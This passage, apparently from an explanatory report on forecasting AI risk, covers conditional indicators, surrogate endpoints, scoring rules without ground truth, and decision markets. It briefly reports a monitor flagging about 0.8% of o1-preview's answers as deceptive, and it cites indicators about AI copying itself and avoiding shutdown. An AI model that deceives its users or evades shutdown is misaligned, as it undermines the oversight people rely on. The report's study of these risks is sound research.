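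The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of that fall had little to do with the debate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The best indicator for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and the worried group was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find a model with dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who distrusted long theoretical arguments said a real demonstration would move them, and the worried group would be reassured if years of progress went by without one. Even so, for the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected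 to shrink the gap only from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Two popular topics, the near-term economic effects of AI and its progress on many capabilities, did not look like strong indicators for settling the dispute. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Much more of the disagreement seemed to be about speed. When the Institute asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, a difference that no question resolving by 2030 is likely to settle.

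### What has happened since

Most of the 2030 indicators cannot resolve as "no" for years, but some can resolve as "yes" early, and the one on deceptive behaviour by AI appears to have done so. One way to satisfy it is for a leading lab to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. In September 2024, a month after the Institute released its questions, OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for o1-preview that a monitor had flagged about 0.8% of the model's answers as deceptive. This reading is not an official resolution, but the clause is hard to read in a way that excludes OpenAI's report.

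The superforecasters had given this indicator a 32% chance of occurring by 2030 and said that, on average, it would roughly triple their estimate of extinction risk. The worried experts had given it 66% and would have raised their estimate by only a tenth. A superforecaster who hasn't tripled their estimate since 2024 still has a reasonable defense, because the Institute called the question a "warning shot" and a monitor flagging one answer in 125 hardly counts as one. The raters may have been picturing the question's most dramatic clause, but it was decided by the one that was easiest to satisfy.

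Another study shows that a condition can be met sooner than experts expect. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, who thought that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold before 2030, but it already had.

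To test directly whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would, researchers can ask the same people again after an indicator resolves and compare their new estimates with their old conditional ones. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this once the 2030 questions have resolved. Until then, the evidence is indirect. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of seven superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. Either events or the exercise of thinking through sixteen scenarios could have caused the two changes.

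The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a larger panel, whose latest round repeated a question from the summer of 2025. Repeating a question can show whether people update, but without earlier conditional forecasts it can't show whether they update as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has the questions needed for a public test: the extinction question, four of the indicators, and conditional questions linking each indicator to extinction.

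### The raters' record on AI

The VOI ratings came from superforecasters, a group that has forecast AI progress poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts that 169 experts and superforecasters made on 38 questions in 2022. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

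More recent forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with events and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI models had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems,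 was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Todd's scoring was more likely to catch forecasts that were too low than ones that were too high, because many were for the end of 2026 and Todd scored them in October. A forecast that was too low could already have been proved wrong, while one that seemed too high still had two months to come true. Todd's own median of $225 billion for revenue from frontier AI may turn out to be too high. The misses are also related, since faster progress in general would make forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue all look too low.

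Forecasters did better in some other evaluations. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent to a survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath in 2025 (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved) and reasonably close on most other tests, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. Over all 38 questions in the Institute's tournament, which also covered climate, nuclear and biological risks, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

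Superforecasters probably underestimate how quickly AI capabilities will advance, rather than being bad at forecasting in general. This error affects some parts of a VOI rating more than others. The earlier forecaster gave an indicator a 20% chance and would move her probability of catastrophe to 30% if it occurred or 5% if it didn't. If the indicator's true chance was 50%, its VOI score barely changes, from 13.6% of the maximum to 12.7%, but her probability of catastrophe should have been 17.5% instead of 10%. In a case like this, someone who underestimates AI progress could still choose good indicators while being badly wrong about the risk.

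Anyone can correct the first kind of mistake by using a better probability for the indicator. The other half of the rating, what the indicator implies about 2100, can't be corrected this way. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so their scores don't help in choosing whose conditional forecasts to believe.

### A link that nobody has scored

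In 2030, scorers will be able to grade each superforecaster's probability that AI systems would cut many people off from money or votes. But this indicator looked informative because of a further claim, that such an event would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Nobody will be able to grade that claim in 2030 without some way of scoring forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown. Converting a strategic question into early indicators therefore still leaves an unscorable judgement about how the indicators affect the long-run outcome, but people can at least see that judgement and argue about it.

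There is little evidence that people make such judgements well. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters' initial conditional forecasts often contradicted their other answers. Some forecasts implied that the indicator and extinction together were more likely than extinction overall. The survey software caught that mistake, but it could not detect wrong answers that were consistent with each other.

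Even the direction of the link can be unclear. Serious harm from AI would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The worried experts in the conditional-trees study said that AI cutting people off from money and votes would nearly double the risk of extinction. When a reader questioned this, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the worried group in its adversarial collaboration, many of them the same people, thought escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage would lower the risk, mostly because of the reaction. A government that listed "warning shots" among its indicators without specifying the kind could therefore mistake a sign of higher risk for a sign of lower risk, or the reverse.

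Medical trials that wait for patients to die or recover can take many years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Some surrogates have been disastrously misleading. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first checked that the drugs suppressed patients' irregular beats, then randomly assigned those patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

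In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can be trusted. Researchers usually present Prentice's approach as four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the final outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the final outcome.
4. Once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment says nothing more about the outcome. In symbols, P(U | S, Z) = P(U | S), where S is the surrogate and Z the treatment.

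The heart drugs met the first and third conditions but failed the fourth. They could cause fatal heart rhythms, so a patient whose irregular beats stopped because of a drug was in more danger than one whose irregular beats stopped without it.

Disclosure in the reporting example also fails the fourth condition. If every developer discloses everything, the forecaster puts the chance of an incident at 3.5% with the law, 4.5% with the voluntary channel and 5% with neither. Those three figures would have to be equal for disclosure to be a valid surrogate. Compared with doing nothing, the law lowers her overall estimate from 7% to 4%. If the law did nothing but raise the chance of full disclosure from 20% to 80%, her estimate would fall only to 5.5%. Half of the benefit she expects therefore comes from something other than disclosure, perhaps the agency's power to demand changes to a model. A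 government that judged the law by disclosure alone would miss that half, as well as any harm the law did in other ways.

The fourth condition is difficult to verify in a single trial, so medical statisticians also compare many trials to see whether the treatments that most improve a surrogate also most improve survival. Strategists seldom have even one trial that measured both the indicator and the final outcome, and for human extinction there can't be any. They can, however, test the people and the method on questions with quicker answers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend trying conditional trees in fields where the ultimate question resolves sooner, and the Institute has run an experiment on baseball games. Failure in such tests would be a good reason to distrust the AI ratings, although success wouldn't show that anyone understands AI risk.

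### When money or policy rides on an indicator

An indicator can also stop working because people start to use it as a target. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities try to use them for control.

Suppose the agency in the reporting example will lose its budget unless every developer discloses test results in 2028. Its staff then have a reason to accept a one-page summary as disclosure, and developers have a reason to send one. If the question resolves as "yes" this way, the result doesn't support lowering the forecast from 4% to 3.5%, because the forecaster made that change on the assumption that developers would disclose because they took the danger seriously.

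The indicator on deceptive AI is easier to manipulate because a lab's own report is enough to resolve it. If a regulator tightened the rules each time a lab reported deception, labs could avoid tighter rules by testing less or describing the same results more mildly. A year without reports would therefore become less reassuring as the government relied more on the indicator.

People who bet on an indicator can profit from altering the measurement, which can be much easier than changing what it measures. In April 2026 France's weather service, Météo-France, complained to the police about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, where readings had jumped suddenly. Polymarket used those readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. A month earlier Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, had described threats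 from gamblers whose bets depended on his report on an Iranian missile strike and who wanted him to rewrite it so that they would win.

Both cases involved everyday facts and a quick payout. Strategic indicators would often be easier to corrupt, because many of them depend on a small panel, a single agency or one company's report. Question writers can make tampering harder by requiring several independent sources, and market operators can limit how much anyone may bet on a fact that one person could change. Neither measure helps much against an agency or company that changes its behaviour to get the answer it wants. To account for that risk, forecasters would need to rate each indicator again on the assumption that a policy depends on it, since no policy depended on the indicators when the eight superforecasters rated them.

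## How can a forecast be scored when its outcome comes too late or never?

Nobody can grade a forecast about extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it, or ever check a forecast of what a rejected policy would have done. Even a bet that will resolve can be useless. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that someone whose pay depends on a company surviving has a strong incentive to put its chance of bankruptcy at zero, and that a bet on human extinction has the same flaw.

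Several methods avoid the wait by scoring a forecast against other people's forecasts, so organisers can pay forecasters within days. The hard part is rewarding accuracy rather than mere agreement with other forecasters.

### Predicting another team's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly split skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. In the reporting example, organisers could ask both teams for the chance of a serious incident if the law took effect immediately. If a forecaster says 4% and the other team's median is 6%, her penalty is (0.04 − 0.06)², or 0.0004.

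If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, her best prediction of their median is usually her own best guess at the truth. But forecasters could also settle on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. That remains true only for 500 million if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and expects careful research to lead all of them to the same figure.

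Forecasters also have an incentive to ignore private knowledge. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language will expect a better score if she ignores it when she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, which are more likely to include someone who has. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That chance is much higher if the opponents all read the same news sites. Even if one of them finds the article, that person still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

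In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. A second competed to come closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win only by lottery. These were the median errors, on a standardised scale where lower is better:

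| | Scored on outcomes | Scored on superforecasters | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| Full range of the forecast | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the first measure and slightly worse on the second, and both beat the lottery. But Lehmann points out that the experiment had ordinary people predicting experts, not two equal teams predicting each other. The ordinary people may have assumed that the experts' answers were close to the truth. The experts' scores also depended on real outcomes, which would be impossible for a question about 2100.

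In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. However, their pooled forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 without a sudden change of policy, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The ranking could still be right even if the totals were wrong, but the evidence from later research is mixed. It supports the teams' view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people did relatively little, but offers only weak support for the stay-at-home order, which they considered the best single policy.

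Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such scores "silver-standard". They suggest pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get quick feedback. They also suggest trusting the reciprocal scores only where they help predict real outcomes.

### Paying for agreement but not for copying

The simplest way to score answers without knowing the truth is to reward two people when their answers match. Lehmann describes a computer game from 2004 that rewarded two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. The game therefore collects only what most people know.

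Peer prediction tries to fix this by rewarding people for how well their answers help predict other people's answers. Suppose two experts separately review an AI model's test results and call them worrying or fine. One model in ten is dangerous, and each expert finds the results worrying for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. An expert who finds the results worrying should then put the chance that the other does too at 43%, while one who finds them fine should put it at 12%.

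If the experts earn money only for matching, a worried expert should say "fine", since the other will probably say so. Peer prediction instead treats each expert's answer as a forecast of the other's answer and gives it a Brier score. "Worrying" counts as a 43% forecast that the other expert will say "worrying", and "fine" counts as a 12% forecast that she will. A worried expert can expect a penalty of 0.245 if she tells the truth and 0.343 if she lies, so she should tell the truth, provided that the other expert does.

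Unfortunately, the two experts would do much better by agreeing to call every model fine. Their penalty would be 0.014 each time, compared with an average of 0.127 if they answered honestly. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, online workers repeatedly played a simple game of this kind and soon coordinated on false answers that paid more. Workers who received a flat fee were more honest. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because cheating was easy and answering honestly took no effort.

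Later methods remove the profit from blind agreement by comparing answers across many questions. One approach pays the experts $1 when they agree about the same model, but charges them $1 when one expert's answer about a model matches the other's answer about a different model. Experts who always say "fine" earn nothing overall, because the charges cancel the payments. Honest experts agree about 81% of the time on the same model and 72% on different ones, so they keep an average of about 9 cents per comparison.

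This works only if there are many similar questions, but a government choosing a reporting law has only one. The evidence that such methods make people honest is also thin. The Bayesian truth serum, a relative of peer prediction, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of everyone else's. Lehmann found that most experiments on it simply told participants that honesty would earn them the most. That assurance made people more honest, but it would probably have worked whatever formula the researchers used.

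### A market that stops at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a method for single questions. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The final forecast then stands in for the truth, because the last person has seen the most information. Most forecasters earn a score for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs:

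r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the previous forecast, q is the new one and r is the final one. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because the final forecast comes too soon after theirs to be a fair test.

Suppose the question is whether a reporting law would prevent at least one serious AI incident. The market starts at 50%. Each forecaster has one piece of private evidence, which doubles the odds of "yes" if it is favourable and halves them if it isn't. The market happens to stop after four people, and the last two receive the fee.

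| Forecaster | Evidence | Forecast | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | favourable | 67% | +0.149 |
| Ben | unfavourable | 50% | −0.149 |
| Cara | favourable | 67% | flat fee |
| Dev | favourable | 80% | flat fee |

Ben reported honestly and lost because the later evidence went against his, but he still made the right choice. When he reported, he could expect to earn 0.059 by telling the truth, but only 0.013 by pretending that his evidence was favourable and saying 80%. Cara and Dev would still have added their own evidence, so the final forecast would have averaged about 76%, below his 80%.

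A forecaster can sometimes improve her score by lying if later forecasters know very little. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster's evidence leads her to believe 49%, though other evidence could have led her to 99%. The next person knows almost nothing, so he will nearly copy whatever she reports. If her score depends only on how well her forecast matches the next one, she scores −0.693 for reporting 49% and about −0.055 for reporting 99%, because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones. The design therefore scores people only against someone several forecasts later.

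With a large enough gap, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof makes five assumptions:

- Forecasters are perfectly rational, care only about their average winnings, and know this about each other.
- They start from the same probabilities, including for what evidence each person might have.
- Different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so others can work out what someone saw.
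- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's evidence says nothing about another's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is close to conclusive.

Honest reporting is one equilibrium, and everyone repeating the same number is another, although everyone scored after the first person would then earn nothing. If one trader in ten is trying to push the forecast up, there is also about a one-in-ten chance that such a trader makes the final forecast.

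Some real markets already use opinion to settle disputed results. In one system, UMA, holders of a digital token vote on them. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that this leaves no independent check if the vote is manipulated, and that voters may have bet on the result.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Even without manipulation, all these methods are open to an objection about shared errors:

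1. The methods pay forecasters for predicting what others will say.
2. If the others share a false belief, the forecast that pays best will include it.
3. A forecaster who notices the error loses money by correcting it, unless she can persuade the others before the scoring.
4. No outcome ever arrives to prove her right.

So the error can persist, and the forecasters' agreement will look like evidence for it. John Maynard Keynes had a similar worry about the stock market, which he compared to a beauty contest whose judges each try to guess what the others expect the average opinion to be.

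Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, reply that traders who need to coordinate will look for something obvious to coordinate on, and since the question is all they have in common, they will try to answer it. Share prices never resolve either, but they still respond to how well companies are doing. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes a similar case for reciprocal scoring. If all the teams expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on.

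This is a good answer to the worry that forecasters will settle on an arbitrary number. But it doesn't help with shared errors, because people who sincerely try to answer a question can all be wrong in the same way.

Srinivasan and colleagues partially answer the third premise. In their market, a forecaster with better evidence changes the forecasts that come after hers, so she can profit by dissenting. But their proof assumes that people's evidence is independent, so it doesn't cover the most worrying cases. Suppose three people read the same misleading report, and each treats the others' forecasts as independent evidence. The forecast rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, though the one report justified only 67%. Although nobody has lied, the first person earns 0.211, more than Ann did.

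People can also make the opposite mistake of treating different evidence as the same. *Collective intelligence in science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely explanations, of which the first is true. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the first a 50% chance. Together they know enough to be certain of the first. But if they see only each other's probabilities and wrongly assume that they learned the same thing from the same source, they will both stay at 50%.

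A stronger reply is to check some of the forecasts against real outcomes. Lehmann notes that proper scoring rules still reward honesty if there is only a chance that anyone will check the answer. A funder could ask forecasters about ten studies, then pick one at random to repeat and score. The forecasters wouldn't know which one, so they would have a reason to be honest about all ten. This can work for a research budget, but not for comparing the effects of two laws over a decade, because a government can't repeat the decade under a different law.

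There is also some evidence that agreement tends to go with accuracy. In one study that Lehmann reviews, researchers used five peer-prediction methods to rank people in old forecasting contests and kept only the top tenth. This slightly improved the combined forecasts in many of the datasets. But the crowd knew something about those questions, and a method that identifies good forecasters of next year's elections may not identify good forecasters of risks in 2100.

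Direct tests of self-resolving markets have been small or hard to interpret. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had six participants, which they acknowledge was too few for statistical conclusions. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* reports a larger experiment in which participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn. Self-resolving markets were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but according to Lehmann, so many participants failed a comprehension check that they may not have realised the two kinds of market were different. In another experiment, with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, but on yes-or-no questions they were no better than chance.

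One real market resolved on its own prices. Psychologists had traded on which findings would hold up in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published experiments. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid the traders according to the final prices. None of the psychologists objected, and the market predicted 75% of the results correctly. But Lehmann points out that the traders had expected the replications to decide their winnings. The result is therefore evidence that psychologists can predict replications when they expect to be checked, but not of what they would do if they knew that only the final price mattered.

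Lehmann concludes that organisations should not yet adopt such methods, because the evidence is too weak and most are too complicated for participants to understand.

### Paying for evidence as well as forecasts

Some newer designs have forecasters show their evidence in order to expose shared errors. Osipov and Osipov attach a chat to a play-money market. The market resolves at random, with a chance of "yes" equal to its final price, so a trader who has bet on "yes" gains by convincing the others, and the best way to do that is to post evidence. They discuss an earlier laboratory experiment in which people had to work out the order in which three genes activate each other. The market failed to combine participants' information in half the cases when they could learn from each other only through prices, but the price was almost exactly right every time when all the information was public.

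*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying for the evidence itself. Its main example is a market on which of two AI models is better at a task. Traders can bet, submit test questions with answers, or both. Once the market has collected a set number of test questions, it resolves at random, with better odds for the model that answers more of them correctly. Under one setting of the formula, a model that gets 60% right has an 88% chance of winning against one that gets 40% right. Hossain and colleagues prove that traders can gain very little by lying or holding back evidence. An AI model checks the submissions, and traders can stake money to challenge its decisions.

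This improves on scoring forecasts against other forecasts, because an outsider can read the test questions and notice that they all measure the same narrow skill. But the market would still resolve in favour of whichever model did best on that skill. The design also needs evidence that clearly supports or refutes each option. Test questions provide that, but a case study of another country's reporting law may support both sides.

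### When the forecasters are copies of one AI model

Copies of a single AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so they violate the assumption of independent evidence. If the errors of ten forecasters have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only about as reliable as that of 1.2 independent forecasters.

Under reciprocal scoring, a copy could predict the other team's median by working out its own answer, so both teams would score well whether or not they were right. In a self-resolving market, the later copies would add little evidence of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster gains by lying under that condition.

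Comparing answers across many questions wouldn't help either, because it can detect copies that always give the same answer but not copies that respond to the same irrelevant detail. Suppose two copies call an AI model worrying whenever its test report is long, and half of the reports are long. They would always agree about the same model but only half the time about different ones, so they would keep 50 cents per comparison, while the honest experts kept 9 cents.

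The nearest evidence comes from markets on whether scientific findings will replicate. Chakravorti (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that markets combining people with algorithmic traders matched or beat fully artificial ones, with a few exceptions. A review on PREreview, a preprint review site, describes an artificial market that predicted that all 30 findings in a test would replicate, with prices between about 0.62 and 0.76. A market that predicts every finding will replicate can't identify the ones that won't. The comparison is loose because algorithmic traders need not be copies of one language model.

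Osipov and Osipov suggest an optional first step that could help, which is to publicly prompt a language model for the arguments on both sides before trading begins. Traders would then earn money only for adding to the model's output, and nobody would mistake ten repetitions of that output for ten pieces of evidence. But everyone would also start from the model's mistakes, and correcting them would require input from people, different models or real outcomes.

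## How do decision markets and futarchy work?

A decision market derives conditional forecasts from prices rather than from the probabilities people state. People bet on how each option would turn out, and whoever has to choose can compare the prices. Under futarchy, a proposed form of government, the prices determine which option is chosen. Both ideas come mainly from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and both depend on a simple kind of contract.

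### Splitting a dollar

Suppose an organisation will choose option A or option B, and either could turn out well or badly. A market operator takes a dollar from a trader and gives her four contracts, one for each combination of choice and outcome. Each pays $1 if its combination occurs and nothing otherwise. Exactly one will pay, so the trader's dollar covers the payout. The trader can sell the contracts she doesn't want.

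Suppose trading settles at these prices:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Both contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $0.24 | $0.16 | $0.40 |
| Option B | $0.33 | $0.27 | $0.60 |

The four prices have to add up to about a dollar. If they came to 95 cents, anyone could buy one of each, return the set to the operator for $1 and keep 5 cents.

Someone who holds both A contracts will receive $1 if the organisation chooses A, whatever happens afterwards. The price of the pair therefore puts the chance of that choice at 40%. Dividing the price of "A and good" by the price of the pair gives the chance of a good outcome if the organisation chooses A:

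P(good | A) = P(A and good) / P(A) = 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%

For B, the figure is 0.33 / 0.60, or 55%. A therefore has the higher implied chance of a good outcome. The "B and good" contract costs more only because the organisation is more likely to choose B. *Decision Markets* (Hanson, 1999) uses the same arithmetic to compare crime with and without gun control.

Contracts can also pay according to a number, such as a share price or a welfare index that runs from 0 to 1. The price of a contract that pays the index value if A happens, divided by the price of one that pays $1 if A happens, estimates the average value of the index under A.

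### Called-off bets and the alternative

The more familiar design has a separate market for each option. In the market for option A, a trader pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if A turns out well. If the organisation chooses option B, the operator calls off the bet and returns her 60 cents. She can't win or lose anything under B, so she only needs to think about what would happen under A. The price is therefore the conditional probability that A turns out well if the organisation chooses it.

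The refunds prevent traders from withdrawing their profits, or betting them elsewhere, until the organisation decides. Suppose she buys 100 of these contracts for $60 and sells them for $75 after the price rises. The operator has to hold her $15 profit, because it must undo both trades and take the profit back if the organisation chooses B. In *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, a post on the prediction-market site Manifold, BoltonBailey (2025) recommends a single market in the four contracts instead, which is "combinatorial" because it prices combinations of events.

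The trader can make the same bet there. She buys 100 "A and good" contracts for $24 and 60 of each B contract for $36. She gets her $60 back under B, and either $100 or nothing under A. Once the chance of a good outcome under A reaches 75%, she spends another $25 in total on 100 "A and bad" contracts and 25 more of each B contract. She can now exchange 85 complete sets for $85, which is all the money she has spent. Her leftover contracts will pay $15 if the organisation chooses A. If the chance of that is still 40%, she can sell them for a certain profit of $6.

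This design can also tie up less money. Someone who buys 100 called-off contracts on a good outcome under each option must put up $60 for A and $55 for B, although the operator is certain to refund one of the bets. With the four contracts, the two bets overlap and she needs only $60. BoltonBailey acknowledges that a well-designed platform could release some of the money in called-off bets too. The four contracts would still have the advantage of letting her sell a position that depends on the choice.

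The idea is older than Manifold. Hanson's *Policy Markets* described called-off bets in April 1996, using the example of the chance of war if President Clinton were re-elected. It suggested the four contracts to avoid the paperwork of cancelling trades.

Neither design makes it easy to profit from knowing only that A is better than B, although the organisation most needs to learn this. Suppose a trader is sure that A's chance of success is 10 points higher than B's, not 5 points as the prices imply, but doesn't know either chance. If she bets on A and against B, she could still lose if both prices are too high and the organisation chooses A. BoltonBailey suggests making each bet larger the less likely its option is to be chosen. If the market gives A a 40% chance of being chosen and B a 60% chance, she could buy 250 called-off contracts on A (100/0.40) and sell 167 on B (100/0.60). Her expected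 profit is then $5 whatever the true chances of success are, provided that they differ by 10 points and the market is right about how likely each choice is.

When there are many combinations and few traders, a trader may find nobody to take the other side of a bet. In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson solves this with an automatic market maker built from a proper scoring rule. Like a self-resolving market, it pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, but it scores forecasts against the real outcome. The sponsor pays for the overall improvement and can cap its loss in advance. If four contracts start at 25 cents each and the logarithmic score is multiplied by $10,000, the sponsor can lose at most $10,000 × ln 4, or about $13,900.

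### Chief executives and aid projects

Hanson applied the idea to chief executives in *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down*, posted the day after *Policy Markets*. Boards are often slow to remove a failing chief executive, partly because chief executives help pick board members. Hanson proposed a market in each company's shares where trades count only if the chief executive leaves within a year. If the price in that market stayed well above the ordinary share price, the board would have a clear signal that investors wanted a change.

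That comparison understates the difference. Suppose the shares would be worth $120 under a new boss and $100 under the current one, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. The ordinary price will be about $110, so the benefit of replacing the boss looks like $10 instead of $20. Hanson's later versions compare two conditional prices, one for dismissing the boss and one for keeping him or her.

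In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) imagines a company, OldTek, whose charter forces the board to act on these prices. The board must dismiss the chief executive if, for 90% of the last week of a quarter, buyers in the "dismiss" market offer more than sellers in the "keep" market ask. A disgruntled junior employee can trade anonymously, but the chief executive has to trade under their own name so that everyone can see any attempt to prop up the price.

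GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014), notes published by a charity evaluator, records a guess that such markets for the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, would cost about $1 million to set up. Hanson also proposed testing whether companies that followed the prices later did better than those that went against them. The result would be hard to interpret because a board that ignores clear warnings about its chief executive may be running the company badly in other ways.

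The conversation also covered aid. An organisation choosing between projects, such as water-purification schemes, could open markets on how much each would reduce deaths in its region, then fund the one with the largest predicted reduction.

### The Policy Analysis Market

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded an early attempt to build such markets for a government. Hanson gives an insider's account in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. The market would have covered eight Middle Eastern countries, with traders forecasting military activity, political stability, economic growth and US involvement in each. Traders could also have bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighbouring countries, and how that would affect oil prices.

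The combinations were difficult to trade. In an early trial, a dozen students using real money made only about a dozen trades in a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tested an automatic market maker in the laboratory, where six traders set 255 prices in five minutes. It found the market maker more accurate than the alternatives. The team planned to give 100 testers $100 each in September 2003 and open to the public in January 2004. The subsidy was only $50,000, so the team limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars.

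On 28 July 2003 two senators accused the project of planning to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. Hanson says this was false, although a sample screen on the project's website listed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. The Pentagon cancelled the programme the next day. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress that "maybe they got too imaginative", according to AFP's *Pentagon terminates scheme for online betting on future terrorist attacks* (2003). Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, say the agency chose not to use political capital to defend a tiny programme.

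DARPA's *FUTUREMAP PROGRAM CANCELED* (2003) described the research as a way to predict and prevent terrorist attacks. It asked whether adversaries could manipulate the prices, and whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to stop attacks. The second question points to a flaw in ordinary prediction markets. If a high price leads the police to prevent an attack, traders who correctly foresaw it lose their money. Conditional contracts can reduce this problem by letting traders bet separately on what will happen if the government acts and if it doesn't. The cancellation shows how politically toxic bets on violence can be, but because the market never opened, we don't know whether its prices would have been accurate.

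### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

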